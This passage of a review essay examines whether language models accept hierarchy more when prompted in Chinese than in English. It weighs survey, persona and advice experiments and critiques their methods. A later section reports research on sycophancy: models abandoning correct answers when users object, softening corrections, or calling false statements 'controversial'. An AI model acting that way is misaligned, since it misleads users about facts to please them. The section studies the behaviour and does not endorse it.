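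Farid and colleagues rely more on the models' judgments of particular actions. They had the models read moral dilemmas in six languages and decide whether an action was permissible. They then scored each dilemma's wording with a dictionary that links words to moral foundations, and checked which kinds of wording went with which verdicts. In both Chinese and English, the models were less likely to permit an action if the dilemma contained more authority-related words. The other four foundations also worked in the same direction in both languages.

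This is indirect evidence against a special Chinese respect for authority. A dilemma can contain words about authority because somebody follows an order or refuses one, so we can't tell from the pattern whether the models favored authority. Most of the dilemmas were also translations. In a smaller set that people wrote separately in each language, Farid and colleagues compared the models' choices with the moral values of the human annotators. Authority did not predict the models' choices in either Chinese or English.

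### Naming a country instead of changing the language

Luther and Brown's personas can separate the effect of language from that of nationality, at least on their index. The table gives the model's power distance scores when it answered as an average person from each of the two countries.

| Model | American, in English | American, in Chinese | Chinese, in English | Chinese, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
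| GPT-4.1 | 17.5 | 94.25 | 100.0 | 96.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.0 | 66.0 | 82.75 | 78.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.5 | 25.5 | 28.25 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5 | 5.75 | 7.25 | 85.5 | 44.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13.25 | 25.0 | 34.5 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4 | 48.5 | 20.5 | 48.25 | 15.75 |
| Average | 25.9 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 51.8 |

Changing the persona from American to Chinese raised the average score by 37 points in English but only 12 in Chinese. The persona's nationality had an especially strong effect on GPT-5. Its score was nearly the same in both languages when it played an American, but rose to 85.5 when it played a Chinese person in English.

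Five of the six models gave the Chinese persona a higher power distance score in English than in Chinese. GPT-5's score was almost twice as high in English. If prompting in Chinese simply brought out a more Chinese attitude, the Chinese persona prompted in Chinese should have scored highest. The English scores may be higher because English text about China describes the country's hierarchy from the outside and exaggerates it, but the index is noisy, so the smaller gaps are uncertain.

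In Chinese, GPT-4.1 scored above 90 as an American, as a Chinese person and with no country specified. In English, its score depended heavily on the persona's nationality, at 17.5 as an American and 100 as a Chinese person. If its advice followed the same pattern, an employee who wrote in Chinese and said they worked in Chicago could still get an answer that assumed a very hierarchical office. But a model may treat what users say about themselves differently from a persona it is told to adopt.

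In larger studies, too, naming a country usually matters more than changing the language. In *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), Rigouts Terryn and Bulté put 63 questions from Hofstede's survey and the World Values Survey, an international survey of public opinion, to ten models in eleven languages. Changing the language changed the answers, but telling the models to answer from a particular country's perspective brought them closer to the views of people in that country than switching to the local language did. Doing both brought them no closer than naming the country in English. Whatever the prompt, the models stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

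These results combine all the questions, which range far beyond bosses, so they don't show that country matters more than language for power distance in particular. The same limitation applies to *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, which covers more recent models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B). It distinguishes between telling the model where the user is from, telling it to answer as someone from that country, and asking it how people there would answer. These cues often changed the answers substantially compared with using the local language alone, but they didn't always bring them closer to what people in the country had said.

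The role-play experiment by Tang and colleagues does measure something close to obedience. They had 11 models fill in their collectivism questionnaire as people from different countries. Nine models scored higher on vertical collectivism, which includes submission to the group's authorities, as a Chinese person than as an American. The other two, ERNIE 3.5 and GLM-4-9b, scored the same for both. Qwen2.5 had the largest gap, scoring 95 out of 100 as a Chinese person and 68 as an American. GPT-4o scored 70 and 65.

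Horizontal collectivism, the kind that stresses equality, was by contrast higher for the Chinese persona in four models and lower in five. Averaged over all 11 models, vertical collectivism rose from 71.5 to 80.1 when the persona changed from American to Chinese, while horizontal collectivism stayed at about 86. The models thus portrayed Chinese people as more dutiful and obedient than Americans, but no more cooperative among equals.

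The comparison changed only the persona's nationality, so these are effects of country and not of language. They show what the models assume about Chinese people when told to imitate one. Luther and Brown's results suggest that asking a question in Chinese is enough to trigger the same assumptions in some models but not in others.

### Are Chinese-made models more accepting of hierarchy?

In 2024, Karinshak and colleagues compared four Chinese models (GLM-4, Ernie 3.5, Ernie 4.0 and Qwen-14b) with four American ones (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini). All eight are now obsolete, but the study is still useful because they measured power distance in two ways and got different results.

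For the first measurement, the models rated the 75 statements of the GLOBE survey on a scale from 1 to 7. For each statement, Karinshak and colleagues told the model that it was an entry-level employee, a middle manager or an executive in one of 163 kinds of company. This made 36,675 prompts, and they gave each one to every model three times.

For the second, the models answered 900 questions about specific situations in fewer than 100 words each. A hundred of the questions dealt with power distance, including the one about the new employee and the senior leader's plan. Four models, including GPT-4 and Ernie 4.0, which were also being tested, scored the answers, again from 1 to 7.

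| Power distance (1 to 7) | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of survey statements | 4.70 | 3.41 |
| Written answers | 2.53 | 2.45 |

In the ratings, the Chinese models scored above the neutral point of 4 and the American models scored below it. Both groups' written answers were clearly egalitarian, and the small difference between them was not significant (p = 0.225).

The gap in the ratings probably has little to do with hierarchy. The Chinese models gave higher ratings on all nine of GLOBE's dimensions, including gender equality and assertiveness. They led by 1.29 points on power distance and by the same amount, on average, on the other eight dimensions. We would expect this if the Chinese models tended to pick higher numbers whatever the statement was about. GLM-4 did so to an extreme degree, averaging above 5 on every dimension. It had the highest power distance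 score of all eight models on the ratings (6.44) and the second lowest on the written answers (2.19). Karinshak and colleagues suspect the same problem and trust the written answers more.

The written answers also have weaknesses. Each model gave only 100 on power distance, and GPT-4 wrote 90 of the 100 questions. The near-tie also depends on the scoring formula, which subtracts 0.37 points from every answer in Chinese to align the panel's scores with those of human raters. Without that adjustment, the Chinese models would have been almost half a point ahead. The adjustment may well be justified, but it is several times larger than the remaining gap, and Karinshak and colleagues estimated it from a small sample of answers.

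A more basic problem is that the Chinese models answered in Chinese and the American models in English, so neither measurement can isolate the effect of model origin. Even if the 1.29-point gap were a real difference in attitudes, it could come from the developers' countries, the languages or both.

Luther and Brown avoided this problem because every model in their study answered in both languages. With no country named, the two DeepSeek models averaged 38 on power distance in English and 35 in Chinese, while the four OpenAI models averaged 32 and 42. The Chinese-made models were slightly more accepting of hierarchy than the OpenAI models in English and slightly less accepting in Chinese. Both differences are much smaller than the spread among the OpenAI models, whose scores in Chinese ranged from 0 to 93.

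Across the whole survey, both DeepSeek models scored closer to the United States than to China in every condition. Luther and Brown measured distance by adding up the differences between a model's scores and a country's scores on Hofstede's six dimensions. In English, DeepSeek-V3 was 68.5 points from the United States and 298.5 from China. The closest match to the United States in the study was also DeepSeek-V3, at 63.25 points, when it answered in Chinese as a Chinese person. The exact distances depend on the constants in the formulas, which Luther and Brown fitted to the models' own answers, but only a very large adjustment would make DeepSeek-V3's scores resemble China's.

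Other results also give little support to a national pattern. When given no persona, the four Chinese models in Tang and colleagues' study averaged 26 out of 40 on vertical collectivism, and the six American models averaged 27. Chinese models had both the highest score (34, Moonshot-v1) and the lowest (18, GLM-4-9b). Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found very similar values in all ten models they tested, wherever the developer was based, and Sun and Wang found that a model's origin had no consistent effect on its answers to their items.

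The best evidence on the other side comes from Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*. They asked two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5) whether they agreed with 281 statements from Kialo, a website for structured debates. Beforehand, a group of models had scored what agreeing with each statement would imply about each of Hofstede's cultural dimensions, and four people had checked a sample of the scores. The Chinese models scored higher on power distance, as the Chinese public does. For example, they tended to oppose a ban on unpaid internships, while the American models supported one.

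Debate statements have an advantage over Hofstede's questions because they resemble things users might ask about. But their link to hierarchy can be weak. Someone might oppose a ban on unpaid internships because they think students should be free to accept one, rather than because they accept inequality between bosses and interns. The human checkers often disagreed about such cases, and their power distance scores for the same statement differed by an average of 1.16 points on a scale from −2 to +2.

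Negru and colleagues' comparison also exaggerates the difference between the two groups. They used only the statements that the groups answered differently, and they gave agreement and disagreement equal and opposite scores. The groups could have given the same answer to nearly all the statements about hierarchy and still ended up far apart on the chart. The comparison can show which group leaned further towards hierarchy where they differed, but not how often or how much they differed overall. As in the study by Karinshak and colleagues, each group answered in its home language.

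In a separate test, Negru and colleagues ran every model in both languages and concluded that the models' values were resilient to a change of language. If that holds for power distance, the gap they found would have more to do with the models' origin than with the prompt language. But one of their four models was GPT-4.1, whose score on Hofstede's index rose from 11 to 93 when Luther and Brown switched to Chinese. The same model seems stable when it takes sides in a few hundred debates but very unstable when it answers four questions about bosses while playing an average person. At least part of that rise probably comes from the survey, and looking at the advice a model gives is a sounder way to find out how it treats hierarchy.

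## Does the advice about challenging a boss change with the language?

Two experiments from 2026 address this question more directly than any survey, because they had models advise someone with a problem. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, by the independent researcher Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata, includes a dilemma about a manager who is wrong, and a quarter of Won and Hu's questions are about work. In both experiments, some models' advice changed with the language. But neither shows that models tell employees to keep quiet more often when asked in Chinese than when asked in English.

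### Ten dilemmas, asked in four ways

Jeripity Venkata wrote ten dilemmas on which cultures tend to disagree, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, leave ageing parents for a job abroad or question a doctor's treatment. In the dilemma about challenging a manager, the user knows a better approach than the manager's, but objecting openly could seriously damage the user's career.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered every dilemma at temperature 0. The prompt was in English or the main language of the user's country, with or without a country label such as "I am from China." The translations came from Google Translate. This produced 840 answers across ten countries.

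Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, then judged each answer on a scale from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). An answer's score is the average of the two ratings. These are the results that bear on Chinese, averaged over the ten dilemmas and the three models:

| Prompt language | Country the user names | Country the judges see | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
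| English | None | United States | 4.23 |
| Chinese | None | China | 3.95 |
| Chinese | China | China | 3.50 |
| English | China | China | 3.50 |

The third column matters because the judges' instructions always stated the user's country, even when the user had not mentioned it. A judge who believes the user is Chinese may read "talk it over with your family" as more collectivist than one who believes the user is American. The drop from 4.23 to 3.95 could therefore come from the prompt language, from what the judges were told about the user's country, or from both.

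The other three rows don't have this problem, since the judges saw the same country each time. When the user said they were from China, the average was 3.50 in both languages, but adding that statement to a Chinese prompt lowered the score by 0.45. This fits the survey results, in which naming a country usually mattered more than switching language. It also suggests that the models don't treat writing in Chinese as the same as being from China, or at least that they adapt their advice more when the user says they are from there.

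### Claude and Gemini move in opposite directions

The matching averages for China may hide differences between models. Jeripity Venkata tested each model separately on all nine countries other than the United States, comparing answers to users who gave the same country but wrote in different languages:

| Model | Local language minus English | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.144 | 0.017 |
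| GPT-5.4 | +0.094 | 0.097 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.139 | 0.034 |

Claude became more collectivist in the local language and Gemini more individualist. If they did the same in Chinese, their shifts would have largely cancelled out in the average, but the paper doesn't report the Chinese results separately for each model.

These shifts are small. Each model gave 90 pairs of answers, and two judges rated the answers in whole numbers. Claude's net change is equivalent to one judge lowering its rating by one point in 26 of the 90 pairs. Gemini's is equivalent to a one-point rise in 25 pairs, and GPT-5.4's to a one-point rise in 17. The gap between 17 and 25 is too small to show clearly that GPT-5.4 behaves differently from Gemini, although Jeripity Venkata describes GPT-5.4 as responding to the stated country regardless of language.

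The p-values are also not adjusted for running three tests. The simplest correction would require a p-value below about 0.0167. Claude's is almost exactly at that threshold, and Gemini's is above it.

The judges may have contributed to the shifts. They seem to have read each answer in its original language, and a judge might rate the same advice differently in Chinese and in English. A bilingual human reader could check this, but Jeripity Venkata did not use one and lists that as a limitation.

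The largest gaps were in German and Portuguese, not in Asian languages. Users who said they were from Germany received advice that scored 0.25 lower in German than in English, while advice to Brazilians scored 0.25 higher in Portuguese than in English. We would not expect the largest drop to be in German if the languages of supposedly more hierarchical cultures made the advice more group-oriented.

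### Only twelve answers about the manager

All of these averages cover ten dilemmas, most of which concern family, marriage or religion. Each model answered the manager dilemma twice in each language, once with no country given and once as a user from China. The paper doesn't report the resulting twelve answers separately, so a language effect specific to bosses could easily go unnoticed in the averages.

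The score is also an imperfect measure of deference. If a model advises the employee to tell the manager about a problem because it will hurt the whole team, a judge could reasonably call the answer collectivist, even though the employee would be challenging a superior. The judges saw only the answer and the user's country, not the dilemma.

The judges gave a separate score for authority, but their instructions described the scale only as running from collectivist to individualist. A 5 for authority could therefore mean strong deference or strong independence. Jeripity Venkata takes a high score to mean deference and reports an average of 3.15 over all the dilemmas, using only DeepSeek's ratings because Llama's hardly varied. That average is hard to interpret without knowing how DeepSeek applied the scale.

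The wording of the dilemma may also limit the effect of language. It says that the workplace dislikes open objection, which implies a hierarchical office, so the model has less reason to infer hierarchy from the language. A prompt in which the user says only that the boss is wrong and asks whether to speak up would probably be a better test.

### The comparison with local people

Jeripity Venkata compared the models' advice with answers to the wrong survey question, so the paper doesn't support its claim that all three models are more deferential to managers than people in the users' own countries are.

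For each dilemma, the paper takes an item from the World Values Survey as a measure of local opinion and converts each country's average to the same scale from 1 to 5. It then subtracts:

gap = score of the advice − local value

A positive gap is supposed to mean that the advice is more individualist than local people are, and a negative gap that it is more collectivist or deferential. The manager dilemma had an average gap of −0.26, the only clearly negative gap among the ten dilemmas.

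The local value for that dilemma comes from question 71, which the paper labels "authority". In its questions for China, the World Values Survey (2023) lists question 71 as confidence in the government and question 45 as respect for authority. The paper uses question 45 to measure attitudes to divorce.

The error goes beyond the labels, because the paper's numbers fit answers about confidence in the government. On question 71, 1 stands for a great deal of confidence and 4 for none at all. Counts published by the World Values Survey (2024) give averages of 2.92 for the United States and 3.32 for Mexico. The paper's local values are 1.00 for China, the lowest possible, 4.10 for the United States, and 5.00 for Mexico, the highest possible. If the paper rescaled the averages so that China was at 1 and Mexico at 5, the American value of 4.10 corresponds to a Chinese average of about 1.55, roughly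 halfway between "a great deal" and "quite a lot" of confidence. That is plausible, since Hickel, in *Support for government in China*, reports that 94.6% of Chinese respondents chose one of those two answers in 2018.

The stretching is itself a problem. According to the paper, a value of 5.00 means that a country's average is at the very top of the survey's own scale. But Mexico's average of 3.32 is well below the maximum of 4, and the formula that the paper states would convert it to

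1 + 4 × (3.32 − 1) ÷ (4 − 1) ≈ 4.10

With the stretched values, a country's supposed attitude to managers depends partly on which other countries happen to be in the study.

Suppose a model gives a Mexican and a Chinese employee the same advice, and it scores 3, or balanced. Under the paper's method, the advice would count as two points too deferential for the Mexican employee and two points too individualist for the Chinese one. The difference comes entirely from Mexicans' low confidence in their government and Chinese people's high confidence in theirs. But many people who distrust politicians still do what their manager tells them. And because China's local value is at the bottom of the scale, no advice to a Chinese user could have counted as too deferential.

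The result also reverses if we replace the local values from question 71 with the paper's own values for question 45. The question 71 values average 3.37 over the 84 answers to the manager dilemma, and the gap is −0.26, so the advice must have scored about 3.11. The question 45 values average 2.43, which would make the gap +0.68. The models would then seem more individualist than local people, not more deferential.

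Question 45 isn't a good measure for judging advice about managers either. In the World Values Survey (2023), respondents say whether greater respect for authority in the future would be good, bad or something they don't mind. Somebody could welcome more respect for teachers and the police and still want employees to correct their managers. There is also no reason to think one point on the converted survey scale equals one point on a judge's rating of advice.

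Two more of the paper's five items have the wrong label. Its item for gender roles is about confidence in universities, and its item for obedience is about whether men make better business executives than women. Only the item on religion matches its label. The paper's main result, that the models are 0.76 points more individualist than the people they advise, and its finding that Japan is an exception therefore have no sound basis. Jeripity Venkata had GPT-4o check the choice of items, and it mostly agreed. But GPT-4o was matching dilemmas to the paper's five survey variables, so the check couldn't reveal that a question number belonged to a different topic.

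The error doesn't affect comparisons between answers for the same country, since the local value cancels out. The small language shifts in Claude and Gemini still hold, as does the effect of adding "I am from China" to a Chinese prompt. Gemini's advice was still less individualist than that of the other two models, by a little under half a point. The manager dilemma's score of about 3.11 was also well below the average of 3.81 for all ten dilemmas. The models may well have been more cautious about the manager than about marriage, as Jeripity Venkata says, but caution is understandable when the user has just warned that objecting could ruin their career.

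### Six hundred questions from an advice forum

Won and Hu's experiment (August 2026) used no survey comparisons. Overall, confrontation made up 34.1% of choices in English and 28.8% in the other twelve languages, with the English personas in between.

The appendices show how much this fall varied between languages. They also describe a control in which Won and Hu translated each question into the other language and then back into English before asking it. If translation had changed the meaning of the questions, the models should have made different choices on the back-translated versions than on the originals.

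| Confrontation (%) | Back-translated English | The language itself | English with a native-speaker persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 33.0 | 23.0 | 28.0 |
| Arabic, Persian and Turkish | 36.1 | 27.5 | 31.5 |
| Spanish, Italian and Portuguese | 35.3 | 30.7 | 33.4 |
| German, Dutch and Swedish | 37.2 | 34.1 | 37.0 |

Confrontation fell most in the East Asian languages, by ten percentage points. It fell nearly as much in the Middle Eastern languages and at least slightly in every other group, so the overall shift is not specific to Chinese. Won and Hu show Chinese on its own only in charts without printed values. The East Asian average is therefore the closest available number, and the figure for Chinese could be somewhat above or below it.

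In the East Asian group, a rise in redirection, from 51.6% to 61.2%, accounted for nearly all of the drop in confrontation. Disengagement, the option closest to saying nothing, barely changed, from 15.4% to 15.8%. Changing only the language of the question produced most of the shift. When the models read the question in Chinese, Japanese or Korean but had to answer in English, they chose confrontation 25.0% of the time.

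Translation problems could still explain part of the fall. A clumsy Chinese sentence may translate back into good English, and the control would then miss the problem. Translation was also less reliable for these languages. Only 178 of the 600 Chinese questions passed Won and Hu's strictest quality check, compared with 463 of the Spanish ones. They repeated their analysis with the questions that passed, but the results they report compare native-language answers with persona answers, not with the English baseline.

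The fall also depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Back-translated English (%) | Twelve other languages (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.4 | 19.3 | −19.1 |
| GPT-4o | 39.1 | 31.7 | −7.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 36.8 | 30.8 | −6.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.2 | 29.4 | −5.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.6 | 29.0 | −5.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 24.1 | 18.7 | −5.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 48.9 | 46.3 | −2.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26.1 | 25.5 | −0.6 |

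All eight models moved in the same direction, a more consistent result than any in the surveys. But Claude accounts for more than a third of the total change, and without it the average fall would be just under five points. The change was significant only for Claude and the smallest Gemma model when measured against the original English questions. The two Chinese-made Qwen models changed about as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so there is no sign in these results that where a model was made matters.

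Claude's large fall is in the same direction as Jeripity Venkata's finding that Claude became more collectivist in local languages. But the two results come from different versions of Claude and different measures, so they may not be connected.

### What the workplace questions add

For the 150 questions about work, the models chose confrontation 28.4% of the time in back-translated English, 23.8% in the other languages and 24.7% with an English persona. None of these rates differed significantly from the rate on the original English questions. Disengagement stayed between 13% and 14% in all three. Models seem less inclined to recommend confrontation at work than in most other areas of life, whatever the language, and there is no sign that they recommend disengagement more often when the language changes. These figures average over all twelve languages. Won and Hu chart the topics for each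 language only to compare native-language answers with persona answers, and they warn that many of those differences are not significant because the samples are small.

A question about work may not involve a boss. In one of Won and Hu's examples, the user's teammate keeps answering emails meant for other people. Confrontation includes taking the issue to an authority figure, so advice to speak to the teammate and advice to let the manager handle it would both count as confrontation, even though the second relies on a superior's authority. A fall in confrontation could therefore mean that models send people to their bosses less often.

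The categories are also hard to apply when the problem is the boss. A quiet private talk, like the one GPT-4 proposed in the senior-leader case, counts as confrontation because it is direct. A complaint to the manager's own superior counts as confrontation too. An email making the same objection could count as redirection because it changes the channel. So the ten-point fall in the East Asian languages could come largely from advice that changes how the employee raises the objection but still has them raise it.

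Won and Hu also had the models write advice in their own words, translated it into English and measured its style. The answers to Chinese, Japanese and Korean prompts were less tentative and less attentive to other people's feelings than the answers to back-translated English questions, by about a third of a standard deviation on each measure. This suggests that prompting in those languages did not make the advice more delicate. However, some of the delicacy may have disappeared in translation, since Chinese can soften a request with small particles that have no English equivalent.

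The answers in these languages also included less practical help, such as planning what to say or thinking through the consequences. That could matter a good deal to a nervous employee, who is more likely to speak up if the model also suggests an opening sentence and a good time for the meeting than if it only recommends speaking up.

### Whistleblowing and other nearby tests

No later experiment appears to have compared advice about superiors in Chinese and English. The closest is a test of moral judgement in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026). Six models rated how acceptable various actions were, from 1 to 5, in nine languages including Chinese and English. The actions included whistleblowing, civil disobedience, tax evasion and favouring relatives over better candidates.

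In the first of two studies, the scenarios described the institutional setting explicitly, and language explained less than 0.2% of the variation in the ratings. Powdthavee's second study also included scenarios that left the setting ambiguous. Ratings differed more between languages in those scenarios than in private dilemmas about friends and fairness, and whistleblowing was among the topics where this pattern was clearest. This is only weak evidence that language matters more when a user doesn't describe the workplace, because the direct comparison between ambiguous and explicit scenarios was not significant (p = 0.086).

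The Chinese answers did not fit Powdthavee's theory that models pick up a country's experience of corruption and weak law from its language. Under the theory, answers in Chinese and Danish should differ greatly, but they were almost the same. The expected pattern became clear only when Powdthavee, having seen the results, left Chinese out.

One Chinese-made model's ratings did change with the language. In the first study, DeepSeek-V3's average rating for actions that depend on institutions was 2.71 in English and 2.36 in Chinese, while four American models averaged 2.94 and 2.84. DeepSeek was therefore stricter in Chinese, but this doesn't show that it was more deferential, because the average combines whistleblowing with offences such as bribery and tax evasion. A model can condemn bribing an official without advising employees to protect their bosses. Separate ratings for the whistleblowing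 scenarios would be much more informative.

Two other recent projects study related questions. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) uses dilemmas about Chinese social values, but the model rates how closely an option matches what it would do itself as an AI assistant, so the answers are not advice. *CultureConverse* (2026) simulates conversations with users in East and Southeast Asia and has a category for disagreeing with people or giving them bad news without damaging anyone's standing. The category treats indirect wording, careful timing and the right intermediary as ways to do this, so it is better suited to studying how to raise an objection than whether to raise one.

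The evidence on advice is also already somewhat dated, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all since released newer flagship models that neither experiment covers. Jeripity Venkata tested no Chinese-made models, and Won and Hu tested only two, both Qwen models.

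## Does the model itself contradict people less in Chinese?

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with users to please them, whether or not the users are right. Several studies from 2026 measure sycophancy in Chinese, and most also measure it in English. But deferring to the user is different from advising the user to defer to a boss, so a model could become more sycophantic without becoming more respectful of superiors.

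If Chinese prompts made a model more sycophantic, it would give bolder advice to bold users and more timid advice to timid users, so the average might not change.

Users also repeat claims from other people, and a model may leave a mistake uncorrected because it came from a professor or a textbook. This is closer to deference to a superior, since the source's standing affects the reply. But a model may also trust a textbook because textbooks are usually right.

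### A friend's opinion

*Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad, 2026) tested three models from 2024 in six languages, using 353 opinions from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. Each prompt attributed an opinion to "one of my friends" and asked whether the model agreed, disagreed or was neutral. GPT-4o translated the prompts and sorted the replies.

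| Model | Agree (English → Chinese) | Disagree (English → Chinese) | Neutral (English → Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39 → 151 | 219 → 46 | 95 → 156 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63 → 63 | 39 → 15 | 251 → 275 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 → 29 | 14 → 23 | 328 → 301 |

Gemini agreed with 11% of the opinions in English and 43% in Chinese, while the share it disagreed with fell from 62% to 13%. GPT-4o mini agreed with the same number of opinions in both languages, but in Chinese it disagreed less often and was neutral more often. Claude both agreed and disagreed slightly more often in Chinese.

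Gemini's jump may not be sycophancy. The opinion belongs to a friend, and a user who reports a friend's view may well hope to hear that the friend is wrong. The tweets also include opinions on both sides of these issues, and a model that agreed with everyone would accept both. Aldahlawi and colleagues found that Gemini accepted 51 opinions only in Chinese, while the other two models accepted five between them. Most of these opinions opposed feminism or abortion, or supported atheism. That looks more like a change in the views Gemini expresses than a general readiness to agree, unless such opinions were common in the set.

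The results don't follow any obvious hierarchy of languages either. Gemini agreed with 153 opinions in French, slightly more than in Chinese, and with only 7 in Portuguese. No native speaker checked how GPT-4o had sorted the Chinese replies, but sorting errors would have to be very common to produce a gap of 112.

### Keeping a correct answer under pressure

In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) tested sycophancy using multiple-choice questions with known answers, because it's hard to say when agreeing with an opinion is a mistake. They took 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 100 from a multilingual version of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. After each answer the user objected, for example with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Pokharel and Agrawal then counted how often the model abandoned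 a correct answer, which separates giving way to the user from not knowing the answer.

| Model | TruthfulQA, English | TruthfulQA, Chinese | MMLU, English | MMLU, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% | 22% | 63% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 48% | 68% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26% | 20% | 25% | 27% |

Qwen, the only Chinese-made model of the three, abandoned correct answers two to three times as often in English as in Chinese. The other two differed little between the languages. So Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed with people more in Chinese, while Qwen 2.5 kept its correct answers more often in Chinese. Neither result could have been predicted from the other, and both models are small or old.

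One of the four objections in this experiment is labelled "authoritative", but it only says the answer is incorrect and asks the model to reconsider. GPT-5.4 mini gave way to it more than twice as often as to any other objection. The user never mentions a rank, so this shows sensitivity to bluntness rather than deference to rank. Testing deference to rank would require presenting the same words once as an intern's and once as a director's.

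A model can also stop contradicting someone without agreeing with them. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave three Chinese models 12,165 yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine. When the user stated a wrong belief, DeepSeek-V3.2 with its reasoning mode off changed 12.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones and another 18.4% to "uncertain". Liu and colleagues suggest that switching to "uncertain" may work like face-saving, since it softens the disagreement.

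But no model's overall share of correct answers fell by more than 5.2 percentage points. Unless DeepSeek had very few correct answers to begin with, many of its wrong answers must have become correct even though the user had just stated the opposite. Some of the changes are therefore probably ordinary variation between runs. Liu and colleagues also asked only in Chinese, so their results can't show whether the same models would retreat less in English.

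### Errors inside a request for help

People rarely ask a chatbot to check a claim. More often they mention it in passing while asking for something else. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tests this situation with seven models in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The researchers took 179 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and completed each with its wrong answers, which gave 537 false statements per language. They then placed each statement in three kinds of prompt:

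- a plain question about whether the statement is true
- a student preparing for an exam, who asks for search terms or resources related to the statement
- a professor who asks for academic papers related to it

The student attributed the statement to a textbook, a teacher, a friend, the internet or nobody in particular. The professor attributed it to their own research, a colleague, a friend, the internet or nobody.

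The researchers looked for particular phrases in the replies instead of giving each reply a single label. They classed wording such as "is incorrect" as explicit refutation, and hedges and contrasts, such as calling the statement "highly controversial", as indirect pushback. They also recorded praise and confirmation. Gemini 3.5 Flash did most of the labelling, and two native speakers per language checked a sample.

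Four of the seven models explicitly refuted the errors less often in Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba than in English. Two of these are Chinese-made (the two Qwen 3.5 models) and two are from Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 E4B). The other three (GPT-5.5, Mistral Small 4 and Aya Expanse) didn't show this drop in all three languages, but any of them may have shown it in Chinese. When models pushed back in Chinese, they usually did so only indirectly.

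The Qwen models' shift in Chinese is probably more in manner than in substance. They pushed back almost as often when a false claim was buried in a request as when the user asked directly whether it was true, while the other models did so less reliably. The Qwen models' Chinese replies still tended to indicate a problem, but less bluntly.

Models also pushed back less against errors attributed to a textbook than against errors attributed to a friend, and the effects of authority were similar in all five languages. This is modest evidence against the idea that models give more weight to a person's standing in Chinese. If they did, attributing an error to a teacher or textbook should have reduced pushback more in Chinese than in English.

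The researchers note that the indirectness fits a common view that Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba speakers communicate more implicitly. However, five of the seven models praised users' statements most in Hindi, even though studies of human conversation have found compliments to be especially common in American English.

A shortage of training text may also help explain why Hindi and Yoruba differ from English, but it is a less likely explanation for a gap between Chinese and English. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities six models gave to agreeing and disagreeing replies in 38 languages. All six favoured agreement far more often in languages nearly absent from training data. Mistral 7B did so 28% of the time in well-covered languages and 57% in the rarest ones. English and Chinese are both in the well-covered group.

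### Does an indirect correction still inform the reader?

Softer wording is harmless if readers still learn that the statement is false, but whether they do depends on the phrase. The indirect category in *Pushback in a Haystack* includes "the accurate answer is actually…", which makes the error clear. It also includes "is controversial", which misleads readers about a plainly false statement by implying that experts are divided. A fall in explicit refutation could come from greater use of either kind of phrase.

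The researchers tested the effect on 300 people, 100 each for English, German and Chinese. Participants rated the accuracy of five false statements before and after reading a model's reply to each. They saw one of four kinds of reply: explicit refutation, indirect pushback alone, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, or affirmation alone.

For English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered belief in the false statements. Even then, English speakers called the statements inaccurate in just 46.7% of their final ratings, compared with 28.7% after indirect pushback alone. One likely reason is that the correction took up only two or three lines of replies to these requests, which averaged about 47 lines.

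Chinese speakers, by contrast, significantly changed their beliefs only after replies that affirmed the statement first and then pushed back indirectly. Indirect pushback without the affirmation had no significant effect, so the result doesn't show that Chinese readers are good at hearing a polite "no".

The design leaves other explanations open. Each kind of reply had only about 25 readers per language, and their responses varied widely. The statements also differed between the languages. The researchers limited the replies with only indirect pushback to two lines of correction but describe no such limit for the mixed replies, which may have contained more correction. So it remains unclear whether softer corrections in Chinese leave Chinese readers worse informed, though softer corrections clearly work less well for English readers.

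### A correlation with national power distance

Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, compared models' behaviour in 16 languages with Hofstede's power distance index. In the simulations, ten AI agents played residents of a facility under an increasingly coercive authority figure. Some agents had instructions to refuse harm and protect others, and Fukui counted keywords to see how these instructions changed the group's behaviour. The change correlated with the power distance of a country chosen to represent each language (r = 0.474, p = .064).

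This result can't support a claim about Chinese and hierarchy. The correlation misses the usual threshold for significance, and with 16 data points, a few unusual languages could create or erase it. Fukui chose power distance after it had predicted the results better than individualism did in an exploratory stage. No native speakers reviewed the translations, and nobody in the simulation was asking for advice.

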